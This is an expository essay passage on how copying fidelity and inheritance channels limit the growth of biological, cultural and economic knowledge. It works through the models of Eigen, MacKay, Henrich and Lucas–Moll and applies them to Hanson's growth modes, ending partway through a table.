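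Eigen saw a paradox here for the origin of life. According to *Quantitative Nonequilibrium Pathway from Fundamental Physics to the Emergence and Persistence of Exoplanetary Biospheres* (2026), molecules that copied themselves without proofreading would have made an error in every 100 to 1,000 symbols, which limits their length to about the same number. Enzymes that correct errors would have helped, but specifying them takes a long message, which a molecule can't keep without those enzymes. Life evidently got past this limit. Velten and colleagues give round figures of about 10,000 symbols for RNA viruses such as HIV, a million for bacteria and a billion for humans.

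Better copying therefore lets a lineage keep more information, but the threshold does not show how quickly the lineage will acquire it.

### How quickly selection adds information

According to one argument, the share of offspring that die limits how much information selection can add in each generation. *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, an online essay, traces this argument to the geneticist Motoo Kimura's work in the 1950s. If two parents have 16 children and only 2 survive, selection has picked one child in eight. Picking one possibility out of eight takes three yes-or-no answers, so the gain is at most 3 bits per generation. In general, the limit is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of offspring to survivors, so a couple with four children, two of whom survive, provides at most 1 bit.

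The argument assumes that every death depends on the genes. Random accidents kill offspring without adding information, so the true gain would be lower. Even at a full bit per generation, with 25 years to a generation, a human population would gain only 40,000 bits in a million years, enough to store about two pages of plain text.

In 1999 the physicist David MacKay compared populations with and without sex, and found that sexual ones can far exceed this limit. In his model a genome has G positions, each either right or wrong, and fitness is the number of right ones. The population doubles in each generation and the fitter half survives. The population gains at most about 1 bit per generation if all variation comes from mutation, but on the order of √G bits if children receive a random mixture of two parents' genes.

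A rough calculation shows where the square root comes from. Suppose a genome has a million positions and each individual has about half of them right, but not the same half. The number of right positions then varies between individuals like the number of heads in a million coin tosses, with a standard deviation of 500. The fitter half of the population averages 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, so one round of selection adds about 400 right positions. Sex then reshuffles the survivors' genes, which restores much of the variation for the next round. Without sex, the survivors' offspring are near copies of their parents, so selection soon has little variation to act on. A sexual population would need a few thousand generations to get the other half million positions right, while an asexual one would need at least half a million generations.

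MacKay's assumptions favour sex. He assumes that a large population already contains the right variant of every gene, that the genes' effects add up, and that selection ranks individuals exactly. When the value of one gene depends on another, reshuffling can break up good combinations. An earlier calculation that allowed for sex put the limit for any one part of an organism at a small fraction of a bit per generation, so there is no agreed figure.

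Sex also appears to relax the limit on genome length. In MacKay's model, the largest genome is on the order of 1/u without sex and 1/u² with it. When u is 0.01, that is about 100 positions without sex and 10,000 with it. MacKay marked this part of his paper as needing to be checked, but a simulation by Wei Dai, reported in an addendum to *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, gave the same inverse-square relationship.

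These results cast some doubt on the proposal that growth modes begin with new channels. Sex adds no new store of information, so it is not a new inheritance system, yet in MacKay's model it speeds up the gain of information several hundredfold. If economies are at all similar, a better way of combining what people already know could matter more than a new place to store it. But Hanson lists sex among the innovations that did not seem to change the growth rate, so a large increase in the potential speed of evolution need not show up in his measures.

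All these rates are also per generation. Bacteria can go through several generations in a day, so the same number of bits per generation can mean very different numbers per year. Cultural transmission does not depend on births, since a fisherman can copy this season what a neighbour discovered last season.

### Henrich's model of skill

Most people who copy an expert end up less skilled than the expert. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich (2004) argues that a skill can still improve over time if the group is large enough, because somebody will do better than the expert by luck or experiment, and the others can then copy that person.

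Imagine N people who learn from one another how to make nets. Each has a level of skill, z, and all of them try to copy the best net maker. Henrich assumes that their results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail on the high side. The most common result is a units below the skill of the person they copied, and b measures how widely the results spread. Two properties of the Gumbel curve are needed:

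- The average result is 0.577b above the most common one.
- The best of N results is, on average, b(0.577 + ln N) above the most common one.

The rest follows from the Price equation. As everyone copies the same person, its selection term is the gap between the best net maker and the average one, which is b ln N. Its transmission term is the average change during copying, which is −a + 0.577b. Together they give

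Δz̄ = −a + b(0.577 + ln N)

Average skill stops declining when the right-hand side reaches zero, at a population of

N* = e^(a/b − 0.577)

For a skill with a/b = 7, N* is about 616 people. For an easier skill with a/b = 3.5, it is about 19.

As in Eigen's formula, copying losses have a direct effect, while the force that offsets them has only a logarithmic one. Reducing a by one unit of b helps as much as multiplying the number of learners by 2.7. Andersson and Read (2016) note in *The evolution of cultural complexity* that Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd called the process a "treadmill of cultural loss", because a population has to keep producing improvements just to keep what it has.

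In Henrich's model, unlike in Eigen's formula, errors can also help, because a wide spread of results makes an accidental improvement more likely. If copying were perfect, a and b would both be zero and the skill would never change. Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016), in *Innovation in the collective brain*, accordingly argue that the rate of innovation depends on variation, fidelity and the number of people in contact. Singh, Acerbi and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond social learning*, add that faithful copying matters only if people are willing to give up their old methods.

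Henrich developed the model to explain the history of Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians used only about 24 kinds of tool, while Aboriginal Australians on the mainland had nearly all of these and hundreds more. At Rocky Cape, a Tasmanian site, the ratio of stone tools to bone tools rose from 3 to 1 7,000 years ago to 15 to 1 4,000 years ago, and bone tools disappeared about 500 years after that. Stone tools, meanwhile, became somewhat finer.

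In the model, isolation reduced the number of people who learned from one another. If a/b is 8, N* is about 1,670, so a fall from 4,000 learners to 1,000 turns slow improvement into decline. After the same fall, a skill with a/b = 3.5 still improves, but more slowly, which could explain why stone tools did not get worse. Henrich puts the number of learners in Tasmania at 800 to 1,000. With 1,000 learners, any skill with a/b above about 7.5 would decline until people used techniques that were easier to copy.

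Henrich argues that a cool maritime climate can't explain Tasmania's simple toolkit, because people in Tierra del Fuego, where the climate was similar or harsher, made bone-tipped arrows in 14 steps with seven tools. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and had contact with groups to the north. But nobody had measured a or b for any of these skills. Henrich hoped experimental archaeologists would do so. Until someone does, figures such as 616 and 19 only illustrate the formula.

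### The dispute over population size

In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016), Vaesen, Collard and colleagues object first to the assumption that everyone copies the best person. In their simulations, population size made no difference to skill when children learned only from a parent, or when people copied whatever was most common. They cite field studies suggesting that people in small societies learn mainly from their parents.

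Henrich, Boyd and colleagues reply in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that the assumption was deliberately cautious. If a small population loses skills even when everyone finds the best person to copy, it will lose them more easily when people choose badly. They also read the field studies differently, as showing that children learn first from their parents and later from anyone who does better, especially in activities such as hunting, where skill varies greatly. Henrich's original paper had already covered the case where a share p of learners copy the best person and the rest copy their parents. The whole right-hand side of the formula is then multiplied by p, so skill changes more slowly but N* stays the same.

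That last result holds only if children copy their parents with no loss on average. If they lose as much as people who copy an expert, the formula becomes −a + b(0.577 + p ln N). When half of learners copy their parents, this squares N*, raising it from 19 to about 346 for the easier skill and from 616 to about 380,000 for the harder one. Population size still matters in this version, but whom people copy matters much more than the reply suggests.

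*Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* reports Bentley and O'Brien's suggestion that the effect of population depends on using the Gumbel curve, or one like it, instead of the normal curve to model learners' results. Henrich had tried a logistic curve and found little difference, but its upper tail is much like the Gumbel's. Exceptional results are rarer under a normal curve. A fall from 4,000 learners to 1,000 lowers the expected best result by about 1.1 standard deviations under the Gumbel curve and by about 0.4 under the normal one.

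Vaesen and colleagues also point out that a shrinking population has options besides switching to simpler techniques. People can practise longer to make up for the lack of gifted teachers. If a group that used to catch 100 fish a day with nets now catches only 90, it may keep using nets because it has fewer people to feed, or it may trade for other food.

Vaesen and colleagues' account of Tasmania is more damaging. They say that bone points are the only kind of artefact Tasmanians definitely gave up, and that these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. Tasmanians went on making things that were harder to produce, including woven baskets. The two sides also disagree about the boats, which Vaesen and colleagues call seaworthy canoes and Henrich calls crude rafts that women often had to tow by swimming. Henrich and colleagues left Tasmania for a separate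 paper and stressed that the theory does not depend on the Tasmanian case. If Vaesen and colleagues are right about the bone points, Tasmanians lost a skill they should easily have been able to keep, and the model does not explain why.

Comparisons between societies give mixed results. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested population size alongside at least one rival explanation. Two supported an effect of population and six did not, and four of the six found that toolkits varied only with environmental risk. *Expanding the causal menu* cites another tally in which more than two-thirds of tests went against the hypothesis. The supportive results come from societies that farm or herd. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013), for example, found that larger populations had more varied and more complex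 toolkits in a sample of 40 farming and herding groups. But larger societies also have more specialists. A full-time blacksmith can master harder techniques through practice, even though fewer people are learning the craft, so the correlation may have little to do with Henrich's mechanism.

Henrich and colleagues object that most of the negative studies measured the wrong population. N is the number of people who share information, which can be far larger than the census population of any one group if neighbouring groups are in regular contact. The objection is reasonable, but it also means that researchers can always blame a failed prediction on unrecorded contacts unless they measure those contacts independently.

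Experiments do not settle the matter either. Henrich and colleagues cite several in which larger or better connected groups accumulated more skill. But in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, successive participants made paper planes, and the planes flew further over the generations only when each participant could learn from one predecessor, not two or four. This was despite the larger groups producing better planes to copy. An exploratory analysis suggested that participants in these groups had too many designs to keep in mind and so copied less selectively. This suggests that learners benefit from access to more people's knowledge only if they can pick out the best of it.

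### Raising the level and raising the rate

A new channel could increase the amount of knowledge once, or it could make knowledge grow faster from then on. Only the second change gives a lasting new doubling time. A toy model shows the difference.

Let K be the number of useful techniques that a society knows. In each generation, people combine old techniques into new ones and so add a share g of K, while imperfect copying loses a share d. The channel can hold at most C techniques. The next generation then knows

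K × (1 + g − d) techniques, up to a maximum of C

Suppose a society starts with 1,000 techniques, g is 3 percent, and d is 2 percent unless stated otherwise. The table compares four channels.

| Generation | Capacity 1,000 | Capacity 10,000 | Capacity grows with content | Capacity grows with content, d = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 2,705 | 2,705 | 7,245 |
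| 300 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 19,800 | 380,000 |
| 500 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 145,000 | 20 million |

The first channel is already full. The second raises the level of knowledge tenfold, after which growth stops. With the third, knowledge keeps doubling every 70 generations. The fourth loses less in copying, which permanently cuts the doubling time to 35 generations.

For the first 231 generations, the second and third channels give the same results. At 25 years per generation, that is almost 5,800 years in which nobody could tell from the growth figures whether the new channel had a limit. Hanson's farming mode lasted only about seven doublings, a 128-fold increase. If knowledge grew in step with population, a channel with a fixed capacity 128 times that of the old one could have produced the entire mode. Steady growth within a mode is therefore weak evidence that its channel had no limit.

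Unlimited heredity does not guarantee growing capacity. A DNA chain of 100 symbols holds only 200 bits, however many sequences are possible. To store more, a lineage needs longer chains, and the error threshold restricts their length. A society can get around a similar limit by dividing its knowledge among many people or books, so that no one has to remember all of it and an error in one book does not spoil the others.

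The third and fourth channels have room to grow, but they produce steady doubling only because the model assumes that new techniques appear in proportion to the number already known. Suppose instead that people add 20 techniques per generation, however many they already have. With d at 2 percent, knowledge settles at 1,000 techniques, where gains and losses balance. Improving fidelity by halving d raises only this level, to 2,000, even if the channel has unlimited room.

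Henrich's formula doesn't produce steady doubling by itself either. With a, b and N fixed, skill rises by the same amount each generation, not by the same percentage. If the copying loss a grows in proportion to skill, because harder techniques are harder to learn, skill eventually reaches a ceiling proportional to 0.577 + ln N. Increasing the number of learners from a thousand to a million would then less than double the ceiling.

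Growth could continue if knowledge also increased the number of people. *Greater than the sum of its parts?* (2017) models societies in which some innovations let the land support a larger population, which in turn can sustain more innovations. The number of cultural traits rises as a power of population size, much faster than logarithmically, so small changes in population have large effects. Whether better copying raises the level of knowledge or its rate of growth thus depends on how strongly existing knowledge helps people produce more, which is also a central assumption in economic models of copying.

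## How faster copying can raise economic growth

Economists have built models in which people become more productive by copying one another, and in some of these models the growth rate follows directly from the speed of copying. The economists were not writing about inheritance channels, so treating a new channel as faster copying is the proposal's own inference.

### Growth by meeting and copying

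*Knowledge Growth and the Allocation of Time* (Lucas and Moll, 2014) describes an economy in which people divide their time between producing goods and looking for someone who knows a better way to produce them. Each person has a productivity, z, the amount he or she would produce in a year of full-time work. People meet others at random. A learner who meets someone more productive copies that person's z exactly, and otherwise nothing changes. The other person gains nothing and may not notice the meeting. Nobody forgets anything, and there is no land or machinery.

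In the simplest case, everyone has α meetings a year. Let F be the share of people whose productivity is below some level z. These people can rise above z only by meeting someone who is already there, and the chance that a given meeting is of this kind is 1 − F. The share below z therefore shrinks at the rate

dF/dt = −αF(1 − F)

The ratio of people above z to people below it, (1 − F)/F, therefore grows exponentially at the rate α. A rumour or an infection spreads the same way before most people have caught it.

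Turning the spread of methods into steady growth takes an assumption about the most productive people. Lucas and Moll assume that the share of people above z falls in proportion to z^(−1/θ) when z is large. This is called a Pareto tail, and θ measures its thickness. If θ is 0.5, twice the productivity is a quarter as common. At high levels of z, the ratio of people above to people below is then roughly proportional to z^(−1/θ) × e^(αt). That quantity stays the same over time if z grows in proportion to e^(αθt), so the whole distribution of productivity moves upwards at the rate

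g = αθ

Lucas and Moll derive the same formula for this case, and Burger, Lorz and Wolfram prove it in *Balanced growth path solutions of a Boltzmann mean field game model* (2016). A thicker tail also means faster growth in a closely related model from Jesse Perla and Christopher Tonetti's *Equilibrium Imitation and Growth* (2014). As in Henrich's model of skill, improvement depends on having someone unusually good to copy.

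Suppose θ is 0.5 and α is 0.04, which is one meeting every 25 years. Productivity then grows 2 percent a year and doubles about every 35 years. Suppose also that half of all people start with a productivity above 1 and a fifth start above 2, so there is one person above 2 for every four below. In 35 years, this ratio grows by a factor of e^1.4, or about 4, and becomes roughly one to one. The median has then doubled from 1 to 2.

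A meeting in this model means taking over everything that makes another person more productive, so one meeting in 25 years is less implausible than it sounds. Nobody has measured how often this happens. Lucas and Moll take θ = 0.5 from earlier work on American earnings and then set the meeting rate so that the model grows at 2 percent a year, the usual growth rate of output per person in rich countries since the Second World War. The model gives the growth that a given speed of copying would produce, but nobody has yet used it to predict growth from an observed speed of copying.

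In the full model, the meeting rate depends on how much time people spend searching, and growth equals θ times the average meeting rate. The least productive people search full time, while the most productive work almost full time. People search too little because they ignore the benefit their learning brings to those who later copy them. A planner who counted this benefit would choose faster growth.

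### Shortening the doubling time sixtyfold

Hanson's growth modes differ in speed by factors of 60 to 250. In the formula g = αθ, copying 60 times faster can make growth 60 times faster. In the example, people would then meet every five months instead of every 25 years, and productivity would double about every seven months.

A thicker tail could account for little of this increase in growth. Average productivity is finite only if θ is below 1, so raising θ from 0.5 can at most double the growth rate.

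Better fidelity could raise growth more, but its contribution is also limited. The model can be extended slightly so that a learner acquires only a fraction f of the other person's productivity. To reach a level z, the learner must then meet someone above z/f, and such people are only f^(1/θ) times as common as people above z. Growth falls to αθ × f^(1/θ). If θ is 0.5 and learners acquire half of their teachers' productivity, growth is a quarter of what perfect copying would produce, so better fidelity could raise it at most fourfold. For fidelity alone to raise growth by a factor of 60, learners must previously have acquired only about 13 percent of their teachers' productivity.

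All these figures assume an inexhaustible supply of better methods, because a Pareto tail has no upper end. Taken literally, this means that somebody already knows everything anyone will ever learn. Lucas and Moll show that rare discoveries from outside can replace this assumption, provided the discoveries have a Pareto tail of their own. The long-run growth rate is then the meeting rate times the thickness of that tail, however often discoveries arrive. Rarer discoveries do, however, permanently lower the level of productivity. With θ at 0.5, making discoveries a hundred times rarer reduces productivity to a tenth of what it would have been, which is equivalent to a delay of about 115 years at 2 percent growth.

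Luttmer (2012), in *Eventually, Noise and Imitation Implies Balanced Growth*, avoids the inexhaustible supply altogether. Firms imitate one another, but each firm's productivity also drifts up and down by small random amounts. Steady growth can then begin even if nobody is far ahead at the start. Lucas and Moll give the growth rate of a simple version as

g = μ√(2α)

where μ measures the size of the random changes. Berestycki, Novikov and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion of knowledge and the lottery society*, give an equivalent square-root formula for the slowest steady growth that such a mixture of copying and small innovations allows.

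Because growth rises with the square root of the copying rate, this economy needs copying to become 3,600 times faster to grow 60 times faster. In the example, that means a meeting every two and a half days. Faster copying brings stragglers closer to the leaders, so it leaves smaller differences in productivity to exploit. This makes the tail of the productivity distribution thinner, unlike in the first model, where the speed of copying doesn't affect the tail's thickness.

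Luttmer's assumptions are easier to believe, so 60 looks more like a minimum than an estimate. But a new channel might also help people experiment. In Luttmer's formula, growth becomes 60 times faster if the speed of copying and the variance of the random changes, μ², both rise 60 times. A channel that increases both therefore doesn't need to be nearly as extraordinary as one that only speeds up copying.

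### Masters, apprentices and the lead of Western Europe

Before the mid-nineteenth century, most craftspeople learned their trade by working beside someone who already knew it. *Clans, Guilds, and Markets* (de la Croix, Doepke and Mokyr, 2018) builds a growth model around this kind of teaching to explain why Western Europe moved ahead of China, India and the Middle East before the Industrial Revolution.

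Craftsmen in the model differ in their costs, and an apprentice finds out how good a master is only by working with him. After learning from m masters, the apprentice keeps the cheapest method he has seen. He then has an idea of his own and uses it if it is cheaper still. Let k stand for the state of knowledge, which is one divided by the average cost. Costs follow an exponential distribution, for which the best of m masters chosen at random has, on average, 1/m of the cost of a single master. Choosing the best of m masters therefore multiplies knowledge by m, and new ideas add a little more:

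k′ = (m + ν)k

Here k′ is knowledge in the next generation, and ν is the quality of new ideas relative to old ones. If every apprentice had two masters, k would double in 25 years even without new ideas.

The difficulty is that a master can put an apprentice to work and teach him nothing. An apprentice's parents will pay for training only if someone can punish such a master. De la Croix and colleagues compare four arrangements:

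- In the family arrangement, nobody can enforce a bargain with outsiders, so boys learn only from their fathers.
- In a clan, relatives can jointly punish a master who cheats, so boys can also learn from uncles and more distant kin.
- A guild of all the masters in a trade enforces the bargain but restricts the number of apprentices to keep prices high.
- In a market, courts enforce contracts and the state prevents masters from limiting entry.

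Knowledge varies little within a clan. A boy's uncles learned from the same elders as his father, so he gains little from training with an uncle as well, except the uncle's own recent ideas. Without new ideas, a clan's knowledge would not grow at all. Guild masters come from different families and know different things, so knowledge can keep growing as apprentices pick the best of what the masters know. Guilds also encouraged journeymen, craftsmen who had finished their training, to travel and work in other towns.

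The table gives the growth rates that de la Croix and colleagues calculate, with the doubling times worked out from them.

| Arrangement | Masters per apprentice | Productivity growth per 25 years | Population growth per 25 years | Population doubles in about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 1.00 | 0.29% | 0.86% | 2,000 years |
| Clan | 1.06 | 0.30% | 0.91% | 1,900 years |
| Guild | 1.06 | 2.14% | 6.43% | 280 years |
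| Market | 1.08 | 2.87% | 8.60% | 210 years |

Some of these numbers are inputs. The quality of new ideas, ν, is set so that population in the family arrangement grows as fast as one estimate for the world between 10,000 BC and AD 1000. The size of the clan is a guess, though a generous one, since it includes relatives who share an ancestor six generations back. The cost of training is set so that clans and guilds have the same number of masters per apprentice, so the sevenfold difference in productivity growth between them comes entirely from the greater variety of what guild masters know. This takes few extra masters, since a figure of 1.06 means that roughly one apprentice in seventeen learns from a second master.

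De la Croix and colleagues treat China as a clan society throughout and Western Europe as changing from families to guilds in 1250. With Angus Maddison's estimates of historical income, Europe's productivity grew faster than China's by about 2.5 percentage points per 25 years between 1000 and 1820. Over the whole period, that gap multiplies Europe's productivity relative to China's by about 2.2. With estimates by Broadberry, Guan and Li, the gap is much larger, at 4.8 points before 1500 and 7.4 after.

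The model reproduces Maddison's gaps with 1.07 to 1.15 masters per apprentice in Europe, and the larger gaps with 1.22 to 1.29. These numbers are modest, so apprenticeship could account for much of Europe's lead. But nobody knows how many masters apprentices learned from, and de la Croix and colleagues chose the cost of training to make the model match the gap. They acknowledge this uncertainty and the role of other causes, such as science and better farming. They also note that technology advanced fastest after 1600 in the Netherlands and Britain, where guilds were relatively weak. This fits their ranking of markets above guilds, but also the older view that guilds held progress back.

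All four arrangements use the same channel, which is awkward for the proposal about growth modes. A master shows a boy what to do, and de la Croix and colleagues think that printed books played only a limited part in training craftsmen. Yet growth is ten times faster under the market than under the family, because different people learn from one another. Trade can have a similar effect. In *Idea Flows, Economic Growth, and Trade*, Alvarez, Buera and Lucas (2013) model people getting ideas from those they do business or compete with. Cutting a country off from trade in this model lowers its productivity growth, with large effects in the long run. An acceleration in growth is therefore not by itself evidence of a new channel, although a new mode may still require one, since a factor of ten is well short of Hanson's 60.

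### Population growth and income per person

Lucas and Moll keep the population constant, so all growth in their model is growth in income per person. In the apprenticeship model, income per person does not grow in the long run because the supply of land is fixed.

Craftsmen need wool, timber, leather and other products of the land, and the amount of land is fixed. If the population grows while knowledge stays the same, each person has less land to work with and income falls. De la Croix and colleagues also assume that more children survive when income is higher. Better methods therefore raise income at first, but the population then grows and brings income back down. Growth settles at the rate where the loss from crowding cancels the gain from better methods. With land's share of output at one third, population grows three times as fast as productivity, as it does in the table.

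People are still slightly better off in a fast-growing economy, because keeping more children alive takes a higher income. Moving from the family to the market makes productivity grow ten times as fast but gives only a one-time rise of about 8 percent in income per person. The exact figure depends on the simple relationship between income and survival that de la Croix and colleagues adopted for convenience, and they do not believe that population growth actually offset every gain. Even so, someone who looked only at living standards could miss the change completely.

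So a fixed supply of land can stop income per person from growing without stopping the growth of total output. Output grows faster when the population can grow in response. If the population under guilds were constant, output would double in about 820 years instead of 280. The model's production formula also lets skilled labour replace land without limit. Growth would slow much more if craftsmen could not make better use of each piece of land. Where a product needs a fixed amount of some scarce material, better copying eventually adds nothing to the quantity produced.

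In the model, at most two children per adult survive, so population can double no faster than every 25 years. An economy that doubles every 15 years, as in Hanson's industrial mode, must also be raising output per person. His farming and industrial modes therefore describe different kinds of growth, and comparing their doubling times is a poor way to judge how much faster knowledge grew. A farming population that doubles every 1,000 years grows by 0.069 percent a year, which requires productivity growth of only 0.023 percent a year if the land share is one third. Output per person in rich countries has grown by about 2 percent a year since the Second World War, nearly 90 times that productivity growth rate, though part of the increase comes from machinery and other capital.

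Comparing the two is also difficult because modern growth brings new and better kinds of goods, while measuring output as a single figure counts them as more of the old ones. In an interview with Epoch AI, a research group, the Stanford economist Phil Trammell imagines an economy whose only product is horses. More horses make people better off, but no number of horses would give them what a middle-class American has today.

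### When better copying does not raise growth

Copying can spread only what somebody has discovered. Burger and colleagues note that in the basic model nobody can become more productive than the most productive person was at the start. Suppose that one person in a million has the best possible method. If each person has one meeting every 25 years, half the population will have the method after about 345 years. With copying 60 times faster, this takes less than six years. Faster copying therefore produces a burst of rapid growth, which ends once everyone has the best method.

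The problem is milder if discoveries continue but become harder to make. Trammell cites the paper *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) for the finding that over the last century research effort has had to grow three times as fast as productivity. If that relationship holds, a channel that made every researcher 60 times as effective would multiply productivity by the cube root of 60, or about 3.9. Growth would be very fast for a while, then return to its old rate after adding about two doublings. Growth would stay faster only if research effort kept growing faster than before.

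It is uncertain how far back this applies. Trammell also cites Michael Kremer's 1993 estimates for the distant past, in which doubling the population doubled the rate of proportional improvement, with no sign that ideas were becoming harder to find. Trammell once took the contrast with modern figures to mean that discovery was getting steadily harder. He now thinks the two are not comparable, because the early figures measure growth in the number of people and the modern ones measure growth in what each person has. He adds that some modern research may look unproductive because it mainly takes business from earlier inventions. The difficulty of discovery may therefore have slowed growth less in the foraging and farming modes than it does today.

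Faster copying can also discourage discovery. Trammell describes a family of models in which inventors need a temporary monopoly, from a patent or a trade secret, to recover their costs. If rivals can copy an invention at once, inventors may have no reason to pay for developing it. He thinks that models in which research effort is the main limit are closer to the truth, but that the monopoly models deserve more attention.

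Similarly, easier learning lowers the growth rate in one variation of Lucas and Moll's model. In this variation, people who are not searching can still learn better methods from searchers who contact them. Because people can learn without effort, they spend less time searching, and the loss of active searching outweighs the gain from easier learning.

People can also spend too much time learning. Berestycki and colleagues study what happens when even full-time searchers learn slowly compared with the pace of their own small innovations. They find that almost everyone eventually stops producing and only searches, hoping to meet one of the few people who are enormously more productive. They call this a "lottery society". In their formulas, an innovation rate of 0.04 and a maximum learning rate of 0.01 make typical productivity grow by 4 percent a year, while the productivity at which it becomes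 worth doing any work grows by 5 percent, so the typical person falls further behind that threshold every year. No real society could survive this way, because its members would have nothing to eat, but the result shows that people's ability to produce can grow steadily while hardly anyone uses it.

A more realistic difficulty is that learners may be too far behind to understand what more productive people do. In another of Lucas and Moll's variations, the chance of copying someone falls as the gap in productivity widens, down to a minimum, δ. Growth is then θδ times the average meeting rate. If the chance of learning from someone very far ahead is one in ten, growth is at most a tenth of what the same meetings would otherwise produce. Showing people more of what experts do would not help much unless it also made the experts easier to understand.

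The economist Benjamin Jones makes a related argument that as knowledge accumulates, each generation has more to learn before it can add anything, which he calls the "burden of knowledge." Suppose that mastering a field takes 20 years and leaves 40 for using and extending it. If the amount to learn doubles, training takes 40 years and leaves 20. A channel that teaches twice as fast would bring training back to 20 years, but only until knowledge doubles again. A channel 60 times as fast would offset about six doublings of knowledge, nearly as many doublings as in the whole of Hanson's farming mode.

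People can postpone this by specializing, but each discovery then needs more people, who may know little about what the others are doing. Trammell counts language, writing and the internet among the things that have made it easier for many people to work together. A new channel could therefore raise growth by helping specialists combine what they know, even if it didn't shorten their training.

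## Whether past growth modes began with new channels

Faster copying can raise the growth rate in economic models, but history is a harder test of the proposal. If the strong version is right, each of Hanson's growth modes began when a new inheritance channel opened, and a faster mode followed every new channel. The first claim fits the two oldest modes reasonably well, though there is little evidence to contradict it, and fits farming and industry badly. The second claim is false for writing, which no faster mode followed.

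### Hanson's cause for each mode

Hanson thinks one last innovation probably set off each change of mode, because each change was so brief compared with the mode before it. Other innovations may have had to come first, and so many things changed at about the same time that it is hard to pick out the decisive one. In *What Will Be Fifth Meta-Innovation?* he goes from the oldest change to the most recent, and considers the first cause clear, the second somewhat clear, the third plausible but hardly sure, and the fourth only his best bet. He finds it odd that we understand the oldest changes best. The reason may be that historians know a great deal about the eighteenth century that can count against a simple explanation, and almost nothing about how people lived two million years ago.

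The first cause is natural selection, in which reproduction spreads useful variants. It is close to true by definition that this mode began with a new channel, because nothing could accumulate before living things had a way to pass it on. But the growth Hanson measures, in the size of the largest brain, began about 550 million years ago, some three billion years after life did. At the pace of later brain growth, brain size would have doubled roughly 100 times during that delay. Hanson allows that other meta-innovations may have come in between. Brains could not have grown without inheritance, but its arrival did not set the pace of their growth.

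Culture is a better match. In *A History Of Foom*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that early humans became able to copy one another's behaviour reliably enough for useful behaviour to accumulate without genetic change. He thinks a strong capacity for ritual was essential. Language, cooking and life in large, friendly bands helped but may not have been necessary. Chimpanzees also copy one another, but not well enough to keep building on what they learn.

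Culture, like spoken language, is stored separately from genes and copied independently of them, so it passes those two tests. It does less well on the test of unlimited heredity. In *Conditions for Major Transitions in Biological and Cultural Evolution*, Turney (2018) argues that imitation alone allows only limited heredity and that language made cultural inheritance unlimited. If he is right, the channel that Hanson credits with starting the foraging mode was the more limited one, and the unlimited one arrived later without any visible effect on growth.

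When culture began to accumulate is also uncertain. Baker's *Collective Learning as a Key Concept in Big History* reports that stone tools hardly changed between 2.6 and 1.8 million years ago. New teardrop-shaped hand-axes appeared in Kenya 1.78 million years ago, but became common and better made only around 1.5 million years ago. The evidence for accumulation is much stronger after 790,000 years ago. People began to use hearths regularly around then, and later made wooden spears and tools with several parts. Hanson's foraging mode starts two million years ago, so culture may have begun to accumulate at the same time or as much as five doublings later. Baker interprets the record as a gradual change across several human species. No population estimates for that period are good enough to tell whether growth sped up at all.

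Hanson attributes the farming growth mode to a network. Farmers stay in one place, which makes them easier to find and trade with, and their long-distance routes gradually joined into a connected system of travel, trade and conquest. Domesticated seeds and animals moved along these routes. They were useful in many environments and contained earlier farmers' improvements, so recipients did not have to copy anyone's behaviour in detail.

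The seeds come closer than the routes to being a new channel. A farmer who receives a better strain of wheat benefits from the work of everyone who selected it without needing to know how they did it. Crop DNA stores information separately from human culture, with high fidelity and unlimited heredity, and farming societies came to depend on it. Wheat also passes on its characteristics whatever the farmer believes about them, although someone has to know when to sow it. In a comment on Overcoming Bias, a reader suggested that farming had to wait until domesticated species had built up enough genetic adaptations, which are much harder to lose than techniques. But DNA is the oldest inheritance channel, and people had found a new use for it. Whether that counts as a new channel depends on whether one classifies channels by the molecule or by how the economy uses it.

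The routes fit less well. They are not a store of information, and in Hanson's account farming made them possible, so they can hardly have started it. There was also no single network. According to Baker, by 8,000 years ago East Asians were growing millet, and people in the Americas had domesticated maize and llamas, which cannot have depended on trade with Eurasia. Each region may have had its own network, which may have sped up growth once farming was under way.

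Hanson is least confident about industry. He points out that the first burst of productivity came in agriculture and had little to do with machines. Farmers with scientific interests ran small trials on their own land and reported the results, through journals and meetings, to others who grew similar crops in similar conditions. Machines suited this kind of exchange even better, because they work much the same everywhere and people can use an improved machine without learning how to improve one. Hanson therefore guesses that the key change was long-distance networks of experts who shared techniques through mathematics and Latin, with some help from fashion and high-minded aims.

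These networks do not qualify as a new inheritance system. Their members stored knowledge in their heads and on paper, as educated people had done for thousands of years. The networks widened cultural inheritance by putting people with the same problems in touch, much as guilds did by letting apprentices learn from masters outside the family. So two of Hanson's four causes are new inheritance systems, the third is only partly one, and the fourth is not.

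### Dating the channels

Much of the evidence against the strong reading comes from Hanson's own list of innovations that brought no visible acceleration: sex, language, writing, and electronic computing and communication. How much each one counts against the proposal depends on how far it was from a change of mode.

The table below measures that distance in doubling times of the growth mode then under way, because a thousand years is a much shorter time relative to growth in the foraging mode than in the industrial one. Hanson's changes of mode each took less than one doubling, so a gap well under one doubling is compatible with cause and effect, while a gap of several is not, unless the effect was very slow to arrive. The table dates farming to 10,000 years ago and industry to 1780, and takes rough dates for speech, writing and computing from Benzon (2014).

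| Channel | New inheritance system? | Rough date | Nearest change of mode | Gap in doublings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Yes | Over 3.5 billion years ago | Growth in brain size | About 100 | Hit by definition only |
| Sex | No | Over a billion years ago | Growth in brain size | Unknown | Untestable |
| Imitation | Yes, perhaps with limited heredity | 2 million to 790,000 years ago | Foraging | 0 to 5 | Probable hit |
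| Spoken language | Yes, compared with genes | 100,000 to 50,000 years ago | Farming | 0.2 to 0.4 | Undecided |
| Crops and livestock | In part | 12,000 to 10,000 years ago | Farming | Near 0 | Hit, but the channel is farming itself |
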